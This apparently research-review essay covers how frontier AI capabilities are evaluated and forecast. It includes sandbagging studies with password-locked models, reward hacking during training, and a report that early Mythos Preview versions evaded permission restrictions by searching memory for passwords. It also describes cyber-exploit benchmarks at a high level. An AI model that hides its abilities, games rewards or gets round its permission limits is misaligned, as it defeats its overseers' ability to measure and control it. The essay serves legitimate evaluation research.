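In 2024, METR's agents did no better when given more than 500,000 tokens per task. Recent models can benefit from far more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with much larger token budgets than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, the budget was 5 million tokens per attempt, whereas published tests typically allow about 64,000. Scores on this exam, and on tests of mathematics and command-line work, kept rising well past the usual limits. Newer models generally gained more from the larger budgets.

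Models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they had larger token budgets. About 8% of the tasks in one of AISI's collections were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. The length of task that the best models could complete with 80% reliability rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI found that success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. A tester who wants to find where success rates stop rising may therefore have to double the budget several more times.

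A low token budget leads testers to underestimate models most on long tasks, where models are most likely to run out of tokens. If a model fails a 20-hour task after using its whole budget, the tester cannot tell whether it lacked the skill or needed more tokens. More tokens do not help on every test, though. On HealthBench, a test with medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

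In one condition, McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers and told them each time whether the answer was right. This is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attack has worked, but much less so for exam questions, because a user who could check every answer would rarely need to ask. Repeated guessing may explain some of the gain on exam questions, although the researchers had removed the multiple-choice ones.

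### Models trained to hide a skill

Comparing test setups can show which works better, but not how much ability they all miss. To measure that, researchers need models whose hidden skills they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the skill without the password.

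For tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples. One example cannot teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning must have revealed a skill that the model already had.

Training a model on one locked subject tended to unlock others, even when each had a different password, but training on material that had never been locked did little. Fine-tuning on something unrelated is therefore not a reliable way to bring out any hidden abilities a model may have.

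The examples also had to be good. When they came from Llama-7B and contained many mistakes, the models often stayed far below their full performance, however many examples they saw. This is a problem for testing a model that is better at a task than anyone who could write the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues say this problem weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude model.

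Testers who lack good examples can use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a good answer. This recovered most of the programming skill but worked less well for maths, because the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward.

It is less clear how well prompting recovers a locked skill. Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to make the locks resistant to clever prompts, so they consider their models a poor test of prompting. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that prefilling partly recovers locked skills without any training. In prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the answer and has the model continue.

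Hidden abilities may be harder to recover in practice than in these experiments. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, also had success using training to recover hidden abilities, but it used only ten models and one team of testers. It warns that a model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms because of goals it has developed itself. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their models had received special training in the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover than a skill acquired naturally. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

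These testers knew which skill to look for, which is the main limitation for finding unplanned abilities. Someone has to suspect a skill before they can collect good examples of it or reward correct answers. Fine-tuning can therefore correct a test that underrates a known skill, but it is unlikely to uncover one that nobody has thought of.

### Tests that have become too easy

A saturated benchmark underrates the best models because they have no room to score higher. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong post, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of METR's 82 tasks that take a person up to four minutes. That result adds almost nothing to an estimate of how the model would handle a task that takes days. Replying to the post, a commenter who apparently works at METR agreed that the model's real time horizon was beyond what METR could measure accurately. AISI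 has had similar trouble with its longest cyber tasks.

Large differences in reliability are also hard to see when scores are near the maximum. If one model fails 2% of tasks and another 0.5%, the first is four times as likely to fail. On 82 tasks, the expected numbers of failures are 1.6 and 0.4, so the two could easily get the same score, even though the difference would matter a great deal in a job with hundreds of steps.

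### Old models and weak setups

A test can be accurate for the model it covers and still lead readers to underrate current ones. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) studied how often academic papers carry this risk. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. They used a language model to pick out the 18,574 that tested a named model on practical tasks in areas such as medicine, law and coding. They checked its work by coding a sample themselves.

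Researchers compared the best model tested in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time. They measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. Among 12,668 papers with usable scores, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

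The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of the test. For the rest, the audit used an assumed date of 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay, the median gap would be 14.84 points, and assuming a delay of a year, it would be 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

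The audit also found 185 papers from 2026, about 5% of that year's total, whose best model was GPT-3.5 or older. Only 33 of them named such a model. Most of the others wrote only "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5, so some of these papers may have used a newer model.

Papers also often left out how the model was set up. Of those that tested a model capable of reasoning, only 21.2% stated in the full text whether reasoning was switched on. Of those that tested a model capable of using tools, only 5.6% disclosed whether it had access to any. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, which can lead readers to apply old results to new models.

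Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they cannot tell how many conclusions would change with a better model. They illustrate the possible effect with a coding benchmark, where nine successive downgrades reduce a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. This is weak evidence, because six of the nine steps are estimates and the other three also switch to an older model. They expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no such difference. This suggests that outdated models are not the main reason some papers reach negative conclusions, though it does not rule out false failures.

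### When standard tests overstate ability

Models usually do worse with unusual formats. Zheng and colleagues tested models on benchmarks with non-standard tokenizations. Of 120 scores, 115 were lower than with standard tokenization, two were the same and three were higher. The large gains, such as those from regrouping digits in arithmetic, came from tasks that the researchers had designed to benefit from the change.

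A tester who picks an unusual format at random should therefore expect a lower score. For the same reason, a standard score overstates what the model can do with text that is misspelled, badly scanned or deliberately disguised. This is consistent with the evidence that standard formats hide abilities, because a model can have a skill that appears only in a rare format and still be worse at most tasks in that format.

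Multiple-choice questions can make a model look more able than it is, even when their text is clean. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) examined faulty outputs, in which the final answer, the reasoning or both were wrong. In about 96% of Gemma's faulty outputs on one set of true/false questions, the reasoning was wrong but the final answer was right. GPT-4o sometimes benefited from the option "Something else". A model that miscalculates and gets a number that isn't listed may choose that option and be right by accident.

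Testers can also overrate a model by searching for better formats. Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject and guesses on 100 yes/no questions. In any one format, it should get about 50 right. If a tester tries 20 formats and the model makes new guesses each time, its best score will be about 59 on average. A tester who reported only that score would seem to have found a hidden ability. The tester can check by repeating the best format with new questions, on which a guessing model should get about 50 right.

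## Searching for abilities nobody has listed

Better elicitation helps only when testers already have a skill in mind. Researchers have tried to get around this by having one language model invent tasks for another and letting the results shape later tasks.

### Automated capability discovery

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call the model that invents the tasks the scientist and the model that attempts them the subject. In their main run, GPT-4o was both. The program keeps an archive of task families, starting with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!". It then goes through the same steps thousands of times:

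1. The scientist receives a sample of earlier families and writes a new one as a short Python program. Each family has two tasks, with instructions and a scoring rule. The rule either checks the answer with code or has GPT-4o judge it.
2. The program tries the tasks on the subject. The scientist receives the results and can revise the family several times to fix faults or adjust the difficulty.
3. The program finds the five most similar families in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new one is "interestingly new". If not, the program discards it.
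4. The subject attempts the tasks five times, writing out its reasoning, and succeeds if at least 60% of its attempts pass. The family and its result go into the archive, where they can influence later proposals.

After 5,000 rounds, the archive held 1,330 new families in 25 groups, including logic puzzles, legal texts, music and code. The run cost $450, or about 34 cents per family kept. At the end, about a fifth of proposals still passed the novelty check.

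Lu and colleagues paid people who had used chatbots to check the tasks and grades. These people considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Agreement on the grades reached an F1 score of 0.86, where

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of answers the program passed that people also accepted, and R is the share of answers people accepted that the program also passed. The F1 of 0.86 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program counted about 89% of all families as successes. When most answers are right, even a grader that passes everything gets a high F1. If people accepted 75% of the answers, such a grader would have P = 0.75 and R = 1, which also gives an F1 of 0.86.

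People also found many more failures on the hardest tasks than on the easy ones, while the program's pass rate hardly changed. So the program's grading seems least reliable on the hardest tasks, where a new ability would be most interesting. But the participants had at most two minutes per task, so some of the mistakes may be theirs.

### Checking the highlights

Lu and colleagues highlight some simple failures. Asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. The successes they highlight are less convincing. One is a logic puzzle about five houses, which they describe as a new variant with 17 clues that they could not find online. But the version in their appendix has 15 clues and is almost word for word the zebra puzzle that *Life International* published in 1962. GPT-4o gave the published answer, which it could easily have remembered.

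Another success involved describing a solid object from its front, side and top views. Read literally, the front view is seven units tall and the side view is five, so no object fits both. GPT-4o described a pyramid without noticing the contradiction.

Three examples from a run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist have answers that don't match their instructions. Asked to make a cipher from colour words, GPT-4o used animals. Asked to write a sentence in Lojban, an invented language, it wrote in Ithkuil, another invented language. Asked for a language for a species called Resonants, it produced one for "Chromavores". The paper lists the first as a failure and the other two as successes. Each family has two tasks, so the paper may have printed one task's instructions with the other's answer. If so, the cipher example is not evidence of a failure.

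The program also could not tell which results were surprising. The paid participants called about 37% of the results surprising, too many to be a useful filter, and GPT-4o was poor at predicting what people would find surprising. So although the program invented the tasks automatically, Lu and colleagues chose the highlights by hand.

### Questions that adapt to the answers

Later systems make more use of the target model's answers. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) started with an ordinary benchmark. A "profiler" model read the target's answers and reasoning, guessed at a weakness and wrote new questions to test the guess. The program kept the questions the target got wrong, grouped them and described the weaknesses they showed. It found hundreds of weaknesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, tended to link quantum computing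 too closely with human-level AI when making forecasts.

Access to the target's written reasoning helped the profiler write harder legal questions, but not harder questions about politeness or common misconceptions. Weaker models usually also failed questions aimed at strong ones, so a laboratory can reuse some of these questions.

This method finds weaknesses because it discards every question the target answers correctly. *ProbeLLM* (2026) also looks for failures, dividing a fixed budget between exploring new areas and testing variations on failures it has already found. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) is closer to the approach of Lu and colleagues. It derives new task families from old ones and adjusts the tasks according to how hard they were for the models.

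Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, used a model to divide mathematics into 78 skills and write 8,529 tasks. Testing every skill on every model is expensive, so their method estimates the scores of untested skills from those of similar ones. It represents each skill's description as a point z, fits a function f(z) to the scores so far, and can then test the skill whose score is most uncertain:

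z* = argmax Var[f(z)]

For example, results on linear equations and factoring may predict a model's performance fairly well on quadratic equations but not on geometry, so the program tests geometry next. *SecProbe* (2026), which writes security tasks for coding agents, reports reaching its target precision with 244 tasks when it adapted them to earlier results, compared with 328 when it generated them at random.

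But both systems only reduce the number of tests needed to measure known kinds of skill. Afkanpour and colleagues assume that similar skills have similar scores, which is false for many unplanned abilities. GPT-4 could decode text shifted by 13 letters but hardly ever text shifted by 12, though the descriptions of the two tasks differ by one digit. A program that had tested only one of these tasks would confidently predict the wrong score for the other and might never test it. The predictions could still be useful in a search for abilities, because a program can detect when a score is far above its prediction.

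### Experts and users

Experts who explore a model before release can follow up an odd result immediately. They only need to be able to send prompts, although access to tokens or weights lets them try more. The main expense is their time. Brown and colleagues note that a single expert-written question for a hard benchmark can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Open-ended testing doesn't require polished questions, but the testers must know what would be surprising in their field.

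Erziev found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could read hundreds of obscure encodings. Expert testing could produce this kind of result before a model is released. Experts should also record what they tried without success, which users rarely do.

Studying how people use a released model requires little extra computing, since the conversations already exist. It requires safeguards for users' privacy and access to private logs, which outsiders rarely have. Users discovered most of the abilities described earlier, from chess to locating photographs. Logs would also include the failed attempts that nobody posts, so researchers could estimate success rates wherever they can check the answers. The disadvantage is that the model is already in use. Brown and colleagues mention a model that agreed with its users too readily, a fault discovered only after release despite extensive testing.

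### Changing the model's internal activity

With access to a model's weights, researchers can also look for unfamiliar behaviour without inventing new tasks. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector to the model's activity at an early layer and train that vector to change a later layer as much as possible. A simple version of the objective is

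maximise Σₜ ‖Zₜ(v) − Zₜ(0)‖², with ‖v‖ = R

Here v is the added vector, Zₜ is the later layer's activity at token t, and R sets the vector's length. The output hardly changes if R is too small and becomes gibberish if R is too large. At some lengths in between, the model writes fluently but behaves differently. Random vectors of the same length mostly just made the model rephrase its usual answer.

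Mack and Turner had a small base model, Qwen-1.8B, add two pairs of numbers and multiply the sums. The example in the prompt gave only the final answer, so the model did the same and was right 11% of the time. Of the 32 vectors they trained, seven made the model write out the steps, though they never told it to. One of these seven, trained on a single prompt, raised the model's accuracy on new numbers to 63%.

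This is the best example of a search that revealed an ability without starting from a description of it. But step-by-step reasoning was already well known, so the researchers could easily recognise it. They had also trained the model to swap addition and multiplication for one particular pair of numbers, and the method failed to find this subtler behaviour.

Most of the work is in training the vectors and reading the results, many of which are uninteresting. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* used a related method to train 20 modifications of a model, and five of them produced a behaviour that the researcher could interpret and reproduce with a vector. The number of vectors can also overstate the number of abilities. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* reports more than 800 vectors at right angles to one another that all made a model write code. The effects of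 such vectors are often unreliable, as *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) notes, so researchers should check whether an ordinary prompt can bring out the same ability.

### Blind spots and trivial novelty

A model that invents tasks may overlook the same things as the people whose writing it learned from. Lu and colleagues repeated a shorter GPT-4o run three times and got similar collections of tasks each time. They interpret this as a stable signature of GPT-4o's abilities, but it could just as well reflect the tasks that GPT-4o tends to propose. The run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist supports the second reading, because many of the tasks were quite different even though the subject was still GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues sensibly recommend using several scientists.

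None of the 25 groups in the main run is named for encodings or scrambled text. Some individual tasks involved cryptography, and each group had to contain at least 16 families, so other groups may include a few tasks of this kind. GPT-4o could have tested Base64 without being able to read it, since one line of Python can encode a question, but it doesn't seem to have proposed such tasks often. The program could not test split text at all, because it sent every task as ordinary text.

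The novelty check, by contrast, lets too much through. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, GPT-4o accepted 2,873 of 5,000 proposals. Nine of the 46 resulting groups have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired stories. These topics are new, but writing about them may not require a new ability.

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there. Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they missed, which could help here. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ abilities, with m in common, the estimated total is

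N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

If two searches each find 100 abilities, and 50 of these are the same, they have found 150 between them. The overlap suggests a total of 200, with 50 still missing. But if both searches tend to miss the same abilities, their results overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Abilities that neither search would test for don't affect the estimate.

### A small search on a fixed budget

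A laboratory could cover some of these blind spots by varying the form of existing questions systematically. Suppose it takes 400 short questions with answers that a program can check, changes the names and numbers to make memorised answers less useful, and sets 100 aside. It then gives the model the other 300 in every combination of these forms:

| Part of the test | Forms |
|---|---|
| Controls | Plain text; letters replaced at random |
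| Tokenization | Single characters; two different random divisions |
| Altered text | Scrambled letters; reversed words; shifts of 13 and 5; Base64; Morse code; obscure symbols |
| Answer | Final answer only; written steps, then the answer; answer in Base64 |

Twelve forms of question and three forms of answer make 36 combinations, so trying each of 300 questions once per combination takes 10,800 attempts. If the model can answer 1% of questions in some combination, the chance that it fails all 300 is about 5%.

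Before the test, staff should write down the score they expect for each combination, so that they don't decide in hindsight which results are surprising. The score on random letters shows how well the model does by guessing, and the score on plain text shows how well it answers when reading is easy. If the model scores about as well on altered text as on plain text, it can use the altered text. If it scores higher, the plain-text score understated its skill. If it scores very low, staff can ask it to restore the text without answering the question, to find out whether it can't read the text or can't read and answer at the same time.

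A few of the 30 altered combinations could beat the plain text by luck, so the laboratory should test the ten most surprising ones on the 100 questions it set aside, with ten attempts per question and some randomness in the model's choice of tokens. It should test both controls the same way in all three answer forms. This adds 16,000 attempts, for a total of 26,800. At 2 cents per attempt, the search would cost $536, not much more than the main run by Lu and colleagues. With a reasoning model that costs 50 cents per attempt, it would cost $13,400, and the laboratory might have to start with fewer questions.

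The developer can run all of this, but outsiders who can only send text would have to leave out the three unusual tokenizations. The search also covers only what a model can read and write, so it would not have found that a model could play chess, work out where a photograph was taken or name the author of an unsigned essay. The laboratory should reserve part of its budget to look for abilities like these, using automated discovery with at least two different scientists and experts who are free to try whatever they like.

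## What unplanned abilities mean for forecasting dangerous ones

Even a good search can only find the abilities of a model that already exists. Developers and governments also need to judge what the next model will be able to do, because building safeguards and repairing vulnerable software take time. Unplanned abilities make this harder because they can't be predicted from a developer's training plans. The most important case so far came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that was far better at attacking software than its earlier ones.

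### From two exploits to 181

An attacker usually finds a vulnerability, a flaw in the software's code, and then writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. A month later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had, when asked, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

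The best-known comparison measured how often two models could exploit flaws in the browser Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, and Mozilla fixed them in the next version. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit them, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then turned the experiment into a benchmark, on which Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control another 29 times.

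Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Mythos Preview, describes the test. The model received examples from 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had discovered. It had to work out which crashes could lead to control of the program, then write an exploit that read a secret and copied it to another folder. Anthropic ran five trials per category, or 250 trials. If the 181 successes came from these trials, the success rate was 72%.

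That is a huge improvement in reliability, but the range of bugs the model could exploit grew much less. Almost every successful run used the same two bugs, even when the model had started from a different crash. Anthropic repeated the test without those two bugs, and Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Overall, it could exploit four bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

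The test also left out defences such as the browser's sandbox, which confines code from web pages, so an exploit that passed would not have taken over a real user's computer. In another case, though, Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities to escape the sandboxes of both a browser and the operating system.

The jump looks less sudden on a test with partial credit. Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on five levels. Opus 4.6 reached the lowest two levels about 250 to 275 times and the third level once, but never took full control of a program. Mythos Preview reached the lowest two levels 595 times, slightly more than double, and took full control of ten programs. As in the debate over emergence, counting only complete successes makes progress look more abrupt.

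Most of Anthropic's existing tests could not measure how good the new model was. Anthropic used 35 challenges from Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, and Mythos Preview solved every one in all ten trials. Harder benchmarks became available over the next month, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two of them. In ExploitBench, the model has to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of them, and no other model did so with any of them in the same setup. ExploitGym has 898 known flaws in a wider range of software. Within two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

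### Epoch AI's cyber index

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared the model with the general trend. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. An index of this kind assigns each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. In its usual form, the expected score is

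1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is a measure of how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model 4 points above the difficulty scores 98.2%, and one 5 points above scores 99.3%. The difference between the last two is easily lost in noise, so estimates for the strongest models depend on the few benchmarks that are still hard for them.

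On this index, the best models had improved along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview was therefore very probably ahead of the trend, but the difference between a three-month lead and a thirteen-month lead matters a great deal to anyone planning defences.

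Nobody could have drawn the same graph before the model's announcement, because much of the jump comes from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which their developers had not yet released.

The index mostly measures how well models write exploits. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding vulnerabilities. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had access to the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, which came with up to $100 million in credits. An organisation that runs many more searches will find more flaws even if the model is no better.

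Earlier models were also good at this task. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it unaided, so this does not show that the small models could have found the flaws themselves. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provides better evidence. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

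Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which can save human reviewers a lot of time. To measure the advantage properly, someone would have to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and the same code.

### Did Anthropic train the model to write exploits?

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", which, if accurate, means the capabilities were unplanned. They attributed them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

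Carlini and colleagues note that the model used well-known techniques, even where the flaws and the way it combined them were new. When they asked it to exploit some known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published instructions for doing so. The training data probably included thousands of explanations of how to exploit similar flaws, even though it can't have included the newly discovered ones.

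People without inside information have guessed that Anthropic did train the model on cyberattacks, using reinforcement learning. Their argument is reasonable. A program can check whether an attack worked, open-source software provides many targets, and Anthropic already had the systems it needed from training coding agents. It could easily have turned its safety tests into training tasks. Making a model larger tends to improve all its skills somewhat, whereas a big jump in one skill usually follows training on that skill. If the guess is right, Anthropic's statement was either false or very narrowly worded.

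Training may directly reward a skill that nobody planned. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns its reward by exploiting a fault in the training environment instead of doing the task. Anthropic saw some behaviour of this kind while training Mythos Preview. Early versions in internal use also got around restrictions on their permissions, including by searching the computer's memory for passwords. If training rewarded such tricks often enough, the model would have practised breaking into systems without anyone giving it that task.

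Measurements of general ability give Anthropic's account some support. Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general index also showed a jump, with recent progress 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the trend is divided. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead in general ability. Epoch AI estimated that the model was seven months ahead in cybersecurity. The indices use different tests and both estimates are rough, but a general jump of that size could explain much of the jump in exploits.

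The best evidence came in July 2026, with the release of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company intentionally avoided training this model and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives new results on the Firefox test. The table also includes the results for Mythos Preview, on the assumption that it too had 250 trials.

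| Model | Full exploits | At least partial control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 172 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 181 | 210 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 | 218 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 | 225 |

Opus 5 wrote six times as many exploits as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had avoided cyber training for both. So it seems that general improvement can make a model much better at writing exploits, which makes Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview more believable.

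The jump has two other possible explanations. Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, so it may include discussion of the Firefox bugs, which Mozilla had fixed by then. Anthropic also trains its models partly on text written by other models, and some of that text could have come from a model that already had the skill. But memory of those bugs cannot explain the whole jump, because in a test on fully patched open-source programs, Opus 5 took full control of four targets and Opus 4.8 of none.

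The comparison with Mythos 5, however, suggests that something other than general ability affects how well a model writes exploits. Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many general tests, but it wrote 131 Firefox exploits, while Mythos 5 wrote 221. In the test on patched programs, the two models found flaws about equally often, in 79.4% and 80% of targets, but Mythos 5 took full control of 13 targets. The cause could be cyber training, model size or some other difference in training. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5 leaves open whether the company trained Mythos 5 on cyber tasks.

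(It is unclear how much better Opus 5 is than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws. Anthropic's report on Opus 5 gives Opus 4.8 a success rate of 38.5% in this test, while Epoch AI quotes 61.5% from an earlier report. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so one of them may be the failure rate.)

Anthropic could largely settle the dispute by disclosing how many of Mythos Preview's training tasks involved finding or exploiting flaws, and how its exploit scores changed during training. The outsiders are probably right if the scores rose sharply once those tasks were introduced, and Anthropic probably is if they rose steadily along with ordinary coding scores. Training the same model with and without these tasks would give better evidence, and a smaller model might be enough for a first answer.

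If exploit skill follows from general coding skill, every developer whose models become good enough at coding will eventually produce it, whether or not they want it, and coding benchmarks should give some warning. If it requires special training, coding scores will be a poor guide, and forecasters would need to know what developers train their models to do, which is much harder to find out. In that case, developers could also choose not to create the skill. Anthropic experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cyber abilities more than its other abilities.

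The results for Opus 5 suggest that forecasters should watch both. A developer can avoid training a model on cyber tasks and still end up with one that writes working exploits in more than half of its attempts.

### Forecasting methods and their record

The simplest way to forecast an ability is to extend a trend. Epoch AI's trend line would have predicted exploit skill like Mythos Preview's about seven months later than it arrived. Progress was also faster than Anthropic expected on SCONE-bench, a test in which models steal simulated money by exploiting smart contracts, programs that control cryptocurrency. The amount stolen by successive models had doubled every 1.1 months, and Anthropic expected this growth to level off eventually. Instead, Cheng and colleagues found that the doubling time had fallen to 0.7 months for models since Opus 4.5.

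That trend is fragile, however. The updated test has only 12 contracts, and the score depends on how much money each one held. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million. A later model can beat that only by extracting more money from the same contracts, so growth on this test must slow soon even if models keep improving just as fast.

Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. By one measure, it took only two months. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 and judged it about as capable as Mythos Preview of attacking small, weakly defended networks, and Anthropic released Opus 5 to the public that July. But Opus 5 still did worse than Mythos Preview on the Firefox test, and its safeguards are meant to block requests for exploits, so the prediction was not clearly wrong.

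Trends in test scores also don't show how much harm a model could help someone cause. Researchers can measure that directly by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, but such studies can take months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes estimating the result for new models from public benchmarks:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the extra help people get from the model, BM₁ to BMₙ are its benchmark scores, and the β's are weights estimated from studies of older models. The weights can differ between areas, because the benchmarks that predict biological risks may not be the ones that predict hacking skill.

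This is only a proposal, and having too little data would be a serious problem. With five benchmarks and studies of five older models, the formula can normally fit the past perfectly even if the benchmarks have nothing to do with harm, so a perfect fit would be no reason to trust its predictions. The method also assumes that the weights stay the same for new models. For example, Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 on many general benchmarks but writes far fewer exploits, so a formula based on those benchmarks could be badly wrong about one of them.

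Developers can also use smaller models to predict the abilities of a large one before they train it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, cites a method by Snell and colleagues. They fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. They varied the amount of fine-tuning and used the results to estimate how large a model would have to be to show the ability without it. The method could predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

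Forecasting across a fourfold increase in computing power can help a developer decide whether to continue with a planned model, but a new generation may bring a much larger increase. The forecast also covers only tasks the developer chose in advance.

Another approach looks for early signs inside the model during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) used an earlier internal change in each training run to predict when induction heads would form. These parts of a model find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The study also measured the false alarm rate, and the method did well in a final test for which the researchers had fixed their predictions in advance. But induction heads are simple and well understood. Nobody has identified a comparable early sign for the ability to write exploits, which probably depends on many mechanisms.

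### Estimating rare successes

Forecasters can also look for rare successes in current models. Anthropic described Opus 4.6's success rate at writing exploits without human help as near 0%, but the model wrote two Firefox exploits, which is very different from writing none. If it made 300 attempts, the best estimate of its success rate is 0.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 2.4%.

Rare successes matter because attempts are cheap. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. One run found a serious 27-year-old flaw. If a model succeeds on average once in a thousand runs, a test with 250 runs will miss the ability 78% of the time, but someone who spends $20,000 on a thousand runs will probably get at least one success.

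Some outputs are too rare to appear in any practical number of test runs, but anyone who can see a model's token probabilities can still calculate how likely the model is to produce a given text. They can compare many prompts and extrapolate from those most likely to produce it. Suppose the highest probability is one in 10 million among 100 prompts, one in a million among 1,000, and one in 100,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continues, the highest among 10 million prompts, which a popular model receives very quickly, will be about one in a hundred.

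This works best for a short text the tester can write down in advance, such as a password. It is much harder to apply to exploits because so many different programs could do the same job. It also gives the wrong answer if the pattern changes, or if users write kinds of prompts the tester never tried. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists efficient ways of detecting rare or suppressed abilities among the problems that still need research.

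### Elicitation, margins and retesting

Developers can make up for poor forecasts by testing carefully and acting early. Many have a safety framework, a written plan that sets out which abilities to test for and what safeguards to add when a model reaches a certain level.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, has rules for how companies that sign it should assess dangerous abilities. They must use state-of-the-art elicitation and get at least as much from the model as realistic attackers could. They must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test, and update any assessment that new tools or larger computing budgets make out of date.

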